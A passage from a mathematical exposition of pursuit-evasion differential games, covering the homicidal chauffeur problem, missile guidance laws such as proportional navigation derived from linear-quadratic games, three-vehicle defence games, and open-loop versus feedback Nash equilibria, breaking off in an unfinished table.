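
A simpler calculation gives the same number. Suppose the pedestrian starts at a distance $\mu$ straight ahead of the car and runs at right angles to the car's initial heading, while the driver turns towards them as sharply as possible. After a time $\tau$, the pedestrian has moved $\mu\tau$ sideways and the car $1-\cos\tau$. The pedestrian's lead, $\mu\tau - (1-\cos\tau)$, is largest when $\sin\tau = \mu$, which is also when the car draws level. This largest lead is $l^*$, and the pedestrian survives if it exceeds the capture radius.

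| Pedestrian's speed as a share of the car's | Threshold in turning radii | Threshold for a 15 m turning radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.08 m |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.68 m |
| 0.5 | 0.128 | 1.92 m |
| 0.7 | 0.257 | 3.85 m |

The threshold is close to $\mu^2/2$. If tyre grip limits the turn, the car's smallest turning radius grows with the square of its speed while $\mu^2$ shrinks by the same factor, so driving faster hardly reduces the capture radius it needs. Against a pedestrian who runs at 5 m/s, a car whose tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s² needs a capture radius of 1.83 m at 10 m/s and 1.80 m at 20 m/s. Real pedestrians are easier to catch than this because they cannot reverse direction instantly.

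Some papers state the condition too loosely. Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, give a lemma under which capture is certain whenever $\mu^2 + l^2 < 1$. A pedestrian at half the car's speed with a capture radius of 0.1 satisfies that inequality but can escape from most starts. Marchal shows that the inequality instead determines whether the barrier leaves the capture circle at all. This matters when the pedestrian moves at more than about 90% of the car's speed, because a barrier at the threshold would then begin inside the circle, and the derivation above no longer applies as it stands.

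### When the pedestrian can escape

If the capture radius in the example is reduced from 3 m to 1.5 m, then $l = 0.1$ and the barriers now cross 0.27 turning radii (4 m) in front of the car. Together with the usable part, they enclose a small pointed zone ahead of the bumper. The driver can catch only a pedestrian who starts inside this zone. Any other pedestrian can wait for the car to come close, step aside, and do the same each time it returns. Marchal calls this the "toreador case".

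The crossing point also shows a weakness in Isaacs's backward method. The equations extend each barrier past the crossing, and the extra pieces must be discarded. *The Game of Two Identical Cars*, a study of a related chase, reports the same initially puzzling result. Far enough back along a computed path, the evader could have avoided capture entirely with a different policy, although no switch in either player's steering rule indicated this. Anyone working backwards from the end therefore has to compare whole families of paths before trusting any one of them.

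### Why the car first drives away

Suppose the capture radius is again 3 m, so that capture is certain. The corridor is narrowest 7.5 m ahead of the car, where it extends about 1.1 m to each side of the centre line. A pedestrian standing on the centre line there is caught after only 0.9 seconds. One standing 1.5 m to the side can dodge, and the driver must then come round for another attempt. The capture time jumps at the barrier, so a difference of half a metre in the pedestrian's starting position can greatly prolong the chase.

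Turning as hard as possible towards a pedestrian who has dodged can fail. If the pedestrian stands still at the centre of the car's tightest circle, the car goes round for ever, one turning radius away. A driver with a pedestrian close on the right should instead steer left, gain distance, and turn back once there is room to line up.

This applies over a larger zone than one might expect. In the example, a driver with a pedestrian directly to one side should turn towards them at once only if the pedestrian is more than about 3.4 turning radii (52 m) away. The driver could reach a stationary pedestrian with a simple turn at much shorter distances, but the turn takes several seconds, during which a running pedestrian can get inside the car's turning circle.

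A pedestrian close to the car often does best to run after it for a while, because staying near the car keeps it from turning back.

Mahapatra and colleagues show that when the pedestrian is far enough away, the car turns until it points at the spot where the pedestrian started, then drives straight, while the pedestrian runs directly away along the same line. If the pedestrian starts 75 m to the side, or five turning radii, the car turns through 104 degrees in 1.8 units of time. It is then 4.8 turning radii behind and closes the gap by 0.5 radii per unit of time. It makes contact after 11 units of time, or 16.5 seconds.

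Isaacs gave names to the special lines where these patterns of play meet:

- A *universal line* is one that optimal paths join and then follow. The line straight ahead of the car is universal: the driver stops turning and both players run along it. In the case Marchal works out, there is another one behind the car, where the pedestrian is doing the chasing.
- On a *dispersal line*, paths separate. If the pedestrian is far enough behind the car on its centre line, turning left and turning right are equally good for the driver, and the pedestrian has to react to whichever turn the driver picks.
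- On an *equivocal line*, the pedestrian has two equally good options, to keep running at the car and hold the state on the line, or to break off and flee. The driver's best steering is generally somewhere between straight and full lock, and depends on which option the pedestrian takes.

The equivocal line is the hardest to find, because neither player's rule can be worked out from a single path. The calculation requires the paths the pedestrian would take from every point where the pedestrian might flee.

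### What Breakwell and Merz added

Isaacs solved only part of the problem. John Breakwell of Stanford University and his student Antony Merz continued the work with a computer and presented their progress at the first international conference on differential games, in Amherst, Massachusetts, in 1969. Merz's doctoral thesis followed in 1971, and Weintraub and colleagues call it a definitive work on the game. The thesis describes two kinds of line that Isaacs had not found, the *switch envelope* and the *focal line*. Optimal paths reach a focal line from both sides, and the slope of the capture time changes abruptly across it. Bernhard notes that a general method for constructing such lines appeared only in 2005.

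Merz also found that the two parameters affect the kind of solution as well as its numbers. Becker and Garcia count 20 qualitatively different solutions in his work. At one extreme, a car with a capture radius of at least two turning radii needs no detour, and its optimal strategy is to turn hard and then chase in a straight line. The toreador case is at the other extreme. Between the two, the lines appear, disappear and join up differently.

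Marchal treated a broad middle range of capture radii, from 0.128 to 0.866 for a car twice as fast as the pedestrian. Even in this range, he gave up on a complete formula for play close to the car and concluded that numerical computation was unavoidable. Decades later, in *The Classical Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, Pachter and Coates (2018) still found that the complete solution was not readily available, and they worked it out for the parameters Isaacs had started with. In *An Investigation of the Homicidal Chauffeur Differential Game*, Coates built up to the problem by first solving two problems with a single decision-maker and a simpler game of Isaacs's.

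Other researchers kept the car and the pedestrian but changed their aims. In *The Surveillance-Evasion Game of Degree*, the pedestrian starts within the car's range of observation and tries to leave it as soon as possible, while the driver, who may now slow down or stop, tries to keep the pedestrian in view.

### When the driver does not know the pedestrian

All these solutions assume that the driver knows the pedestrian's top speed. The barrier depends on that speed, so a driver who misjudges it may turn towards the pedestrian when driving away would be better. Isaacs thought games with restricted information were the most important area for future research.

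Mahapatra and colleagues gave the pedestrian a choice of two speeds, 0.2 and 0.3, with a capture radius of 0.5. The driver assumes the pedestrian's top speed is the highest seen so far. The pedestrian starts a little over two turning radii to the side, where the driver should turn towards a slow pedestrian but away from a fast one. If the driver knows the pedestrian's true top speed, capture takes 17 seconds. A pedestrian who begins slowly gets the driver to turn the wrong way, speeds up on reaching the true barrier, and avoids capture for 20 seconds.

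That is a gain of 18%, from a single example that starts almost exactly on the barrier for the slower speed. The paper also proves that the trick never helps from starting points where the car should turn towards the pedestrian at either walking speed. The car then makes the same turn in both cases, and a slow pedestrian only loses ground. The driver can't play safe by assuming a very fast pedestrian either, since that leads to needless detours.

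Patra, Jha and Hota (2026), in *Finite-Time Capture by a Dubins Pursuer Against Unknown Evader Strategies*, looked for a steering rule that works whatever the evader does. A Dubins pursuer is one that moves like the car here, at constant speed with a limited turn rate. If $\rho$ is the distance to the evader, $\alpha$ the angle between the pursuer's heading and the evader, and $v$ the pursuer's speed, they set the turn rate to

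$$\omega = \frac{v\sin\alpha}{\rho} + k\alpha .$$

The first term cancels the change in angle that the pursuer's own motion causes, and the second steadily reduces what is left. They prove that, for a suitable range of $k$, capture happens within a time that can be calculated in advance. The pursuer does not need to know the evader's direction or current speed, or even its top speed, as long as that top speed is below a limit that depends only on the pursuer.

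In the simulations, the pursuer moved at 0.5 m/s and the evader, which started almost directly behind it, moved at 0.2 m/s. Capture was guaranteed within 7.89 seconds. Against three kinds of evasion, one of them steered by a human operator, the pursuer took between 1.14 and 1.61 seconds. When both sides followed their optimal strategies, capture took 0.78 seconds. The slower rule has the practical advantage that its turn rate varies smoothly and peaked at 61% of the limit, whereas the optimal pursuer turns at full rate and then abruptly stops turning.

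However, the guarantee requires the capture radius to be larger than the turning radius, and in these simulations the capture radius was two and a half times as large. There is no barrier at such values, so the rule avoids the hardest part of the chauffeur's problem, which is catching a target inside the turning circle.

Knowing a pursuer's turning limit can also help the evader. In *Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer*, Chapman, Weintraub and colleagues (2025) planned a route for a vehicle that must pass a faster pursuer without ever giving it a chance to intercept. Compared with going round the pursuer's full range, the best route took 2.24% less time when they assumed the pursuer could turn instantly, and 5.19% less when they used its real turning limit.

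### Why the proofs came late

The driver's optimal steering changes abruptly with the pedestrian's position. When the pedestrian is far ahead, the driver steers hard right if the pedestrian is slightly to the right, hard left if slightly to the left, and straight if directly ahead. Jumps like this can leave the equation of motion without a solution, as with the fishing boat's on-off rule, so mathematicians first had to decide which rules to allow.

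Bernhard describes several approaches to this problem. Wendell Fleming and Avner Friedman divided time into short intervals, had the players commit to their choices within each interval, and then let the intervals shrink. Nikolai Krasovskii in the Soviet Union widened the definition of a solution to the equation of motion. Each approach came with a proof that the game has a value, but for years it was unclear whether they all gave the same value.

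Another approach dispenses with rules based on the state. A *non-anticipative strategy* takes the opponent's whole sequence of actions and returns one's own, with the restriction that it cannot use the future. If two sequences $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the same up to time $t$, the response at $t$ must be the same too:

$$v_1(s) = v_2(s)\ \text{ for all } s<t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi(v_1)(t) = \phi(v_2)(t).$$

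Both players' actions are then ordinary functions of time, so the equation of motion has a well-defined solution, even though the players still react to each other. Emilio Roxin, Pravin Varaiya, Robert Elliott and Nigel Kalton developed this idea.

Viscosity solutions dealt with the kinks in the value function, as a much simpler problem illustrates. Someone stands at a point $x$ in a corridor with exits at $-1$ and $1$ and walks to the nearer exit at speed 1. This takes time $V(x) = 1-|x|$, which satisfies $|V'| = 1$ everywhere except at the peak in the middle, where $V$ has no derivative.

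But any zigzag with slopes of $1$ and $-1$ that is zero at both exits also satisfies the equation between its corners. To pick out the right function, Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions replaced the missing slope at a corner with the slopes of smooth curves that touch the graph there. Curves that touch from above must satisfy the equation as an inequality in one direction, and curves that touch from below must satisfy the opposite inequality. In the corridor this allows peaks but no valleys, so $1-|x|$ is the only function left. Its peak is a dispersal point, where the walker can head for either exit.

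Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis applied the idea to differential games in 1984. This settled the doubt about the competing definitions, which Bernhard reports all give the same value under the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a continuous value, but the chauffeur's capture time jumps at the barrier. Separate results on the game of kind establish that, in essentially all pursuit games of interest, either the pursuer can force capture or the evader can escape from any given start.

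### Why computing a solution is so hard

The game between the car and the pedestrian has only two state variables. If both players drive cars, their relative heading is a third. Each further car adds three more, so a game with three cars has six. On a grid with 100 points per variable, storing one number per point for three cars takes about 8 terabytes. Bellman called this growth in grid size with each added variable the *curse of dimensionality*.

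Accuracy is another difficulty. The players' strategies depend on the slopes of the value function, and Bernhard points out that a good approximation to the values can still have poor slopes. For the chauffeur game, he cites an efficient procedure by Patsko and Turova that starts from the capture circle and computes successive curves of equal capture time. The
barriers show up where these curves break off. Patsko and Turova also surveyed the game's many variants in *Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2011).

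A recent attempt to do without a grid relies on random samples. Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026), in *HJ-Gauss*, start by adding a small amount of artificial diffusion, of strength $\delta$, which smooths the creases. The error this causes is at most proportional to $\sqrt\delta$. In the special case where the players' combined best choices contribute a term $\tfrac12|\nabla V|^2$ to the equation, the substitution $w = e^{-V/\delta}$ turns it into the equation for the spread of heat. Its solution is an average over normally distributed random points $y$ around the state $x$:

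$$V(t,x) = -\delta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-g(y)/\delta}\right],$$

where $t$ is the time remaining, $g$ the payoff at the end, and the variance of each coordinate of $y$ is $\delta t$. To estimate $V$ at a state, one draws points and averages. Memory grows only in proportion to the number of variables. A million samples in 45 dimensions are 45 million numbers, where a grid would need $10^{90}$ cells.

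Pursuit games do not have this special form, so the method replaces the equation with one that does, solves it, adjusts the replacement to the result and repeats. On two-player pursuit games small enough to solve on a grid, the answers differed from the grid solution by 3% to 20%. In the plotted example, the largest errors are near the edge of the usable part, where the value is steepest. Errors there are a problem because the barrier starts at that edge.

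They also ran a 45-dimensional game with many rockets, in which the repeated corrections shrank almost to zero. The procedure therefore settled down, but not necessarily on the solution of the game. They show that its limit is in general a different function, and a problem of that size is too large to check on a grid. Their largest case, a predator attacking 100,000 starlings, uses a separate value function for each flock, so no single function has to cover all the birds' positions.

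## Guiding a missile against a target that manoeuvres

The chauffeur's problem is hard partly because the car may start pointing in any direction. A missile in its last seconds is usually already close to a collision course and needs only small sideways corrections, which linear equations describe accurately enough. In 1965 Yu-Chi Ho, Arthur Bryson and Sheldon Baron of Harvard University used these equations to model the chase as a linear-quadratic game, whose solution was a steering rule that many missiles already followed.

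Engineers call the rule *proportional navigation*. As *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) defines it, the missile accelerates sideways in proportion to the rate at which its line of sight to the target rotates. If that line keeps the same direction while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. Sailors apply the same test to the compass bearing of another ship. If the line rotates, the missile turns the same way:

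$$u = N\, V_c\, \frac{d\sigma}{dt},$$

where $u$ is the sideways acceleration, $V_c$ the speed at which the distance shrinks, $\sigma$ the angle of the line of sight and $N$ the *navigation constant*. Engineers had found by experience that constants between 3 and 5 worked best.

### The linear-quadratic pursuit game

Let $s$ be the *time to go* until the two vehicles pass each other, and $y$ how far the missile is to the left of the target, measured across the original line of sight. The controls are the leftward accelerations, $u$ for the missile and $v$ for the target. The *predicted miss* is the miss that would result if both stopped manoeuvring now:

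$$z = y + s\,\frac{dy}{dt}, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = s\,(u - v).$$

The second equation follows from the first because $s$ falls by one second every second, which cancels the two velocity terms. It shows that the same manoeuvre changes the miss more if it is made earlier. An acceleration of 1 m/s² held for a tenth of a second changes the miss by 50 cm with five seconds to go, and by 5 cm with half a second to go.

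The predicted miss is the only state the game needs besides the time. The payoff is a cost that the missile minimises and the target maximises:

$$J = \tfrac12 a\, z(T)^2 + \tfrac12\int_0^T \left(\frac{u^2}{c_p} - \frac{v^2}{c_e}\right) dt .$$

Here $a$ is the weight on the final miss, and $c_p$ and $c_e$ measure how cheaply the pursuer and the evader can manoeuvre. Try a quadratic value function, $V = \tfrac12 P(s) z^2$. The Isaacs equation becomes

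$$\tfrac12 \frac{dP}{ds} z^2 = \min_u \max_v \left\{ \frac{u^2}{2c_p} - \frac{v^2}{2c_e} + s P z\,(u - v) \right\}.$$

Isaacs's condition holds, and the best choices are $u = -c_p s P z$ and $v = -c_e s P z$. Both vehicles turn the same way, the missile towards the target and the target away from it. Putting these choices back in leaves one ordinary differential equation,

$$\frac{dP}{ds} = -(c_p - c_e)\, s^2 P^2, \quad P(0) = a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac1P = \frac1a + (c_p - c_e)\frac{s^3}{3}.$$

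If the weight on a miss grows without limit, $1/a$ disappears and the missile's rule is

$$u = -\frac{3}{1 - c_e/c_p}\,\frac{z}{s^2}.$$

This is proportional navigation. The distance is $V_c s$, so for small angles the line of sight is at $\sigma = -y/(V_c s)$ and rotates at the rate $-z/(V_c s^2)$. The navigation constant is therefore

$$N = \frac{3}{1 - c_e/c_p}.$$

The navigation constant is 3 against a passive target, 4 when $c_e/c_p = 0.25$ and 5 when $c_e/c_p = 0.4$. The engineers' range of 3 to 5 therefore fits targets that are clearly less agile than the missile. A ratio of 0.25 means that the target turns a quarter as hard as the missile when both play their best strategies.

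Suppose the missile is closing at 1,000 m/s with five seconds to go and a predicted miss of 100 m. The line of sight then rotates at 0.23 degrees per second. A constant of 3 gives an acceleration of 12 m/s², and a constant of 4 gives 16 m/s². If both sides follow the solution, the predicted miss shrinks with the cube of the time to go, so after 2.5 seconds it is 12.5 m. The acceleration falls linearly to zero.

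### When the target is as agile as the missile

The formula breaks down as $c_e$ approaches $c_p$, because the constant goes to infinity. With a finite weight on the miss and $c_e = c_p$, both vehicles turn equally hard and the predicted miss never changes. If the target can manoeuvre more cheaply than the missile, $1/P$ reaches zero when

$$s^3 = \frac{3}{a\,(c_e - c_p)} .$$

A game at least this long has no saddle point. A bigger manoeuvre always adds more to the payoff by increasing the miss than it subtracts through the penalty for manoeuvring, so the target can raise the payoff without limit.

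A version with fixed budgets behaves better. Baron (1966), in *Differential Games and Manual Control*, gave each side a limited amount of *control energy*, the integral of its squared acceleration. With budgets $E_p$ and $E_e$, the best the missile can guarantee is a miss of

$$|z| - \left(\sqrt{E_p} - \sqrt{E_e}\right)\sqrt{\frac{s^3}{3}},$$

or zero if the missile has energy to spare. With equal budgets, the missile cannot reduce the predicted miss at all.

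### A pilot in place of the optimal pursuer

Baron, by then at NASA, used the budget version to compare a human pilot with the game's solution. An analogue computer flew the target with its optimal evasion, and a NASA research pilot controlled the pursuer from a panel of instruments. In one case the pilot steered in two directions, and in the other only sideways, as in proportional navigation. The pilot made about 50 runs in one afternoon. The best runs missed by about 16 feet (4.9 m) in the first case and 15 feet (4.6 m) in the second.

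The pilot did badly when relying on a scope that showed the target's position, and much better after learning to read the meters for predicted miss. Baron had already rewritten the computer's equations in terms of the predicted miss, because one of the distances it had to represent shrank from 2,832 feet to 2.4 feet under optimal play, and the smaller value was lost in electrical noise.

The pilot tended to start gently, although the optimal pursuer accelerates hardest at the beginning. Performance improved when Baron rescaled the control stick so that full deflection matched the optimal pursuer's maximum acceleration. It also improved after the pilot watched the optimal trajectory several times and learned how much energy should remain at each moment. But these results come from a single subject who was gaining practice throughout the afternoon, and Baron had picked the starting positions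 for convenience.

Baron's report mainly concludes that differential games could be useful for studying how people steer. Its only caution is that games are generally more complicated in theory than problems with one decision-maker. Weintraub and colleagues later took the report to mean that engineers accepted differential games as a source of information for pilots but not yet as a means of automatic control, which is more than the report says.

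### Hard limits on acceleration

Neither the penalties nor the energy budgets rule out brief accelerations larger than a real missile can produce. This mattered little against aircraft. Interceptors could easily outmanoeuvre them, and a warhead made up for a miss of a few metres, according to *Integrated Estimation/Guidance Design Approach for Improved Homing Against Randomly Maneuvering Targets* (Shinar, Turetsky and Oshman, 2007). *Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010) dates doubts about proportional navigation to the mid-1970s, when forecasts of more agile threats suggested that it might fail. An incoming ballistic or anti-ship missile can be about as manoeuvrable as the interceptor, and stopping it may take a direct hit.

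Suppose a missile is exactly on a collision course when, three seconds before impact, the target begins a steady turn at 10 m/s². With a navigation constant of 4, the missile's commanded acceleration climbs towards 20 m/s². If the missile can manage only 15 m/s², it reaches that limit with 1.5 seconds to go and misses by 2.8 m, even though it can turn harder than the target throughout.

S. Gutman's *On Optimal Guidance for Homing Missiles* (1979) dropped the quadratic penalties and put hard limits on both accelerations, say $A_p$ and $A_e$. The payoff is then just the size of the miss. Each side always turns as hard as it can, the missile to reduce the predicted miss and the target to increase it. If both respond instantly, the result is

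$$\max\left\{0,\; |z| - \tfrac12 (A_p - A_e)\, s^2\right\}.$$

With the limits in the example, a missile with three seconds left can correct any predicted miss of up to 22.5 m. It would have hit the target if it had used its full acceleration whenever a miss began to build up.

Real missiles respond with a delay. Let $\tau$ be the time constant of the missile's response and $\mu = A_p/A_e$ the ratio of the two limits, and suppose the target still responds at once. A hard turn just before the end then pays off for the target, because the missile cannot react in time. With times measured in units of $\tau$, the miss the target can force is

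$$A_e\tau^2 \int_0^{\theta} \left[\, r - \mu\,(e^{-r} + r - 1) \right] dr ,$$

where $r$ is the time to go. The first term in the brackets is the target's effect on the predicted miss and the second is the missile's. The best length for the final turn, $\theta$, is where the two are equal. For a target that can pull 100 m/s² (about 10 g) and a missile with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, this gives:

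| Missile's limit relative to the target's | Length of the target's final turn | Miss the target can force |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.56 s | 3.3 m |
| 2 times | 0.32 s | 1.3 m |
| 3 times | 0.17 s | 0.44 m |

Shinar, in *Requirements for a New Guidance Law Against Maneuvering Tactical Ballistic Missiles*, accordingly treats a ratio above 2 as the condition for a small miss distance, and doubts that interceptors can rely on having such a ratio against future ballistic missiles.

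Later versions gave the target a delay as well, as Hayoun and Shima (2017) describe in *Necessary Conditions for Hit to Kill in Missile Interception Engagements*. When both have delays, Shinar and colleagues report that the missile can guarantee a hit from all practically important starting positions if it has a higher acceleration limit than the target and can build up acceleration at least as fast.

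But the improved law requires the target's current acceleration, which the missile has to estimate from noisy measurements. Shinar and colleagues simulated a target that reverses its turn once, with 100 runs for each reversal time. When the reversal came more than 1.6 seconds before impact, the missile corrected its estimate in time. Later reversals produced large misses, even though the theory predicted none. If the estimate is slow enough, Shinar prefers the older law, which does not use the target's acceleration.

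The target also lacks information, because a ballistic missile cannot detect the interceptor and so cannot time its final turn accordingly. Shinar concludes that the missile should reverse direction at random moments, much like Isaacs's battleship under the bomber, and that the defenders should randomise their launch times.

### What each version gets wrong

The quadratic game's main fault is that its commands can exceed what the missile can do. It also penalises the target for manoeuvring, although a target about to be hit has little reason to save effort. Yet a quadratic penalty has some physical basis. *Flyby Distance Pursuit for Guarding a Target with an Inferior Guard* (Israeli, Shaferman and Golan, 2026) uses a flight model in which the extra drag from turning grows with the square of the control, so hard turns reduce speed.

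If the game limits how sharply the missile can turn but does not penalize turning, the missile swings between full left and full right whenever the predicted miss changes sign, even if the change is only measurement noise. When the missile is sure to hit, many ways of steering are equally good, and the solution does not specify which to use.

According to Levy et al. (2018), other researchers refined the quadratic game by adding response delays in 1998 and a running penalty on the state in 2004. The penalty reduces the effect of disturbances. In *Upper Bounds of the Pursuer Control Based on a Linear-Quadratic Differential Game*, Turetsky studied how large the pursuer's commands can get.

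Other work combines the two approaches. In *A mixed L2/Lα differential game approach to pursuit-evasion guidance*, Hayoun, Weiss and Shima keep the quadratic cost but limit only the target's acceleration, and find that a saddle point in open-loop plans exists from only some starting positions. Turetsky, Weiss and Shima (2021) combine the two kinds of game in a single guidance law in *A Combined Linear-Quadratic/Bounded Control Differential Game Guidance Law*.

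Azaryahu and Shaferman (2026), in *Optimal Guidance with Terminal Intercept-Angle Constraints and Acceleration Bounds*, put a hard limit on the missile's acceleration in a quadratic problem with one decision-maker, where the missile must also arrive at a set angle. Their guidance law predicts when the missile will reach the limit and makes it manoeuvre earlier to compensate. When the limit matters, the missile misses by much less than it does under the same law derived without the limit.

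### Defending a target with a third vehicle

An aircraft or ship under attack can launch a defending missile. The game then has three vehicles but two sides, because the target and the defender cooperate. The attacker chases the target, and the defender chases the attacker. If the defender reaches the attacker in time, the payoff is the distance from the attacker to the target at that moment.

Researchers have solved this game in two ways. One uses linear equations and quadratic penalties, as for a single missile. Weintraub and colleagues report that, in this version, as the penalty on the defender's acceleration shrinks to zero, the strategies of the attacker and the target approach the form they would take if there were no defender.

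The other approach lets every vehicle turn instantly. Suppose the attacker and the defender are equally fast and the target moves at a fraction $\alpha$ of their speed. Draw the line of points equally far from attacker and defender. The target is safe if it is on the defender's side of this line or can cross it before the attacker arrives. If the attacker is a distance $d$ from the line and the target is on the attacker's side, at a distance $x$ from the line and $y$ from the straight line joining attacker and defender, Weintraub and colleagues give the condition for escape as

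$$\frac{x^2}{\alpha^2} < d^2 + \frac{y^2}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

For example, suppose the attacker and defender are 10 km apart and each is twice as fast as the target. A target directly between them escapes if it is within 2.5 km of the dividing line. If it is 4 km to the side of the line joining them, it can escape from up to 3.4 km away from the dividing line.

These formulas assume that the attacker has to touch the target. Zhao, Ji and Zhao (2026), in *Three-Dimensional Active Defense of a Surface Target*, give the attacker a capture radius and keep the target on the ground or the sea while the other two fly. Earlier work on capture radii assumed that the attacker flies straight at the point where it will strike. Zhao and colleagues show that it can do better by veering away from the defender, since it only has to come within range. In one example, the attacker wins for 62.7% of the target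 positions on their map. The older barrier gave 59.1% because it wrongly marked some positions as safe.

They also find that a defender directly below the attacker can protect the entire surface by copying the attacker's horizontal movements and climbing as fast as the attacker descends. If the attacker starts at a height of 2, and the defender starts at 0.5 and can intercept at a distance of 1, the attacker never gets below 1.75. An attacker that must come within 1.5 of a target to hit it therefore cannot reach anything on the surface. This result depends on the defender turning instantly and matching the attacker's speed.

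Israeli and colleagues use a more realistic model of flight to study a slower guard protecting a fixed point. Because the attacker may escape capture, they end the game when it reaches its target, and use the closest distance between the two vehicles during the flight as the payoff. An attacker that is allowed to arrive slowly can dodge the guard. If it must arrive at a reasonable speed, it can't make such large turns, because the drag would slow it too much, and the slower guard can catch it.

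### How much of this is in use

The wide use of proportional navigation does not show that missile designers use game theory. They had the rule before 1965, and a constant of 3 also follows from a problem in which the target does not manoeuvre. Even a constant of 4 could have come from trial and error.

The published evidence suggests that the other game-based laws are little used. Shinar complained that the missile community had failed to see the potential of the 1965 formulation. In 2007, Shinar and colleagues wrote that all known guidance laws then in use came from linear-quadratic optimal control without acceleration limits. Israeli and colleagues still describe applications to realistic air and missile defence as limited, and blame the difficulty of solving the equations for anything but linear or very simple problems. Bakker, Rupe and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *Operator-Theoretic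 Methods for Differential Games* that a linear game can give a feedback formula simple enough to use in real time, while real-time control is close to intractable for most nonlinear games.

These statements cover only published work. As with the homicidal chauffeur, a published game may stand in for secret military work, so a game-based guidance law could be in use without appearing in any journal. The comparisons in which game-based laws do better are simulations. Shinar and colleagues cite real tests in which interceptors hit their targets directly, but those targets did not manoeuvre.

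## How a Nash equilibrium is found when interests only partly conflict

In the 1965 missile game, the two sides have opposing interests in a single payoff that includes fuel use, so every hard turn by the target counts as a gain for the missile, even if it doesn't affect the miss distance. In 1969 Starr and Ho gave each side a separate cost function that combines the miss distance with that side's own effort. Costs then stay finite however small the penalty on the target's manoeuvring, whereas the original game could fail to have a solution.

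The two sides now also share an interest in using less effort. When effort counts equally against both, each would do better if the missile used 80% of its equilibrium effort and the target 71%. But the target could then gain a little by raising its effort to 120% of the equilibrium level, which would leave the missile much worse off.

J. H. Case's 1967 University of Michigan report had already extended Isaacs's results to any number of players with separate payoffs. According to Starr, Case used only pursuit examples and did not explore what this extension implied. In *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, Başar (2026) credits three papers with starting the field: two by Starr and Ho, and a 1973 paper by Simaan and Cruz on Stackelberg games.

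Separate payoffs opened the theory to economics because competing firms can all lose, or all gain, at the same time. Starr and Ho sketched a model of $N$ firms that sell similar products and can expand only out of their own profits. If $x_i$ is firm $i$'s capital and $u_i$ the dividend it pays, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(x_1,\dots,x_N) - u_i .$$

The profit $f_i$ depends on every firm's capital, because more output from one firm lowers the prices the others can charge. Each firm maximises its discounted dividends plus its final capital. A firm that pays out less now can grow, but if every firm does this, prices fall for all of them. Starr and Ho left the model unsolved because lower limits on capital and dividends complicate the analysis.

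### Two sets of conditions

For two players and one state variable, let $\varphi_j(t,x)$ be the rival's rule in a feedback equilibrium. The conditions for player $i$, who maximises the payoff defined at the start, are:

| | Open-loop equilibrium | Feedback equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Player $i$ takes as given | the rival's plan $u_j(t)$ | the rival's rule $\varphi_j(t,x)$ |
| Best control | maximises $H_i = F_i + \lambda_i f$ | maximises $F_i + \frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x} f$ |
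| Equation | $r\lambda_i = \frac{d\lambda_i}{dt} + \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x} + \lambda_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$ | $rV_i - \frac{\partial V_i}{\partial t} = \max_{u_i}\left\{F_i + \frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x} f\right\}$ |
| End condition | $\lambda_i(T) = G_i'(x(T))$ | $V_i(T,x) = G_i(x)$ for every $x$ |
| Where it must hold | along one path | at every state and date |

An open-loop Nash equilibrium is found by applying Pontryagin's maximum principle once per player. The players' conditions have to be solved together because each player's best plan depends on the others' plans. With three players and four state variables, there are 16 ordinary differential equations to solve, four for the states and 12 for the costates.

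The feedback column has one Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation per player. Each player's equation contains the rival's rule, which depends on the slope of the rival's value function. At every state and date, the players' controls must also be an equilibrium of the ordinary game that these slopes define.

To see where the two columns differ, differentiate the feedback equation with respect to $x$ and write $\lambda_i$ for $\partial V_i/\partial x$. This gives

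$$r\lambda_i = \frac{d\lambda_i}{dt} + \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x} + \lambda_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial H_i}{\partial u_j}\,\frac{\partial \varphi_j}{\partial x}.$$

The last term is new. The factor $\partial\varphi_j/\partial x$ is how much the rival's control changes when the state changes, and $\partial H_i/\partial u_j$ is how much a change in that control is worth to player $i$. Case's version lacked this term, so Starr and Ho concluded that his version was apparently valid only for fixed plans.

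The term also vanishes in a zero-sum game without limits on the controls. At the rival's best choice, $H_j$ is flat in $u_j$, so $H_i = -H_j$ is too. This is why the difference between plans and rules attracted so little attention while research dealt with strict opponents.

### Two neighbours and a flooded cellar

Two neighbours share a cellar with water in it. Let $x$ be the depth, starting at 1, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the rates at which their pumps change it, which are negative when they pump water out:

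$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u_1 + u_2, \qquad J_i = \int_0^\infty \left(x^2 + u_i^2\right) dt .$$

Each neighbour minimises $J_i$, the damage from the water plus the cost of running one pump. There is no discounting. In all the solutions below, each neighbour pumps in proportion to the depth, $u_i = -kx$. The depth is then $e^{-2kt}$, and each neighbour's cost is

$$\int_0^\infty (1+k^2)\,e^{-4kt}\,dt = \frac{1+k^2}{4k}.$$

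**Feedback.** Try the value function $V = sx^2$ for both. Player 1's equation is

$$0 = \min_{u_1}\left\{x^2 + u_1^2 + 2sx\,(u_1 + u_2)\right\},$$

so the best choice is $u_1 = -sx$. With $u_2 = -sx$ as well, the equation becomes $1 + s^2 - 4s^2 = 0$. Therefore $s = 1/\sqrt3 = 0.577$, which is both the effort coefficient $k$ and the cost per player.

For the open-loop equilibrium, the Hamiltonian is $x^2 + u_1^2 + \lambda_1(u_1+u_2)$, so $u_1 = -\lambda_1/2$ and $d\lambda_1/dt = -2x$. We try $\lambda_1 = 2kx$. Since $dx/dt = -2kx$, the costate equation becomes $-4k^2x = -2x$, which gives $k = 1/\sqrt2 = 0.707$ and a cost of 0.530.

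**Joint optimum.** If the neighbours choose $k$ together to minimise $(1+k^2)/(4k)$, the answer is $k=1$, with a cost of 0.5 each.

| | Effort coefficient $k$ | Depth after one unit of time | Damage per player | Pumping cost per player | Total cost per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
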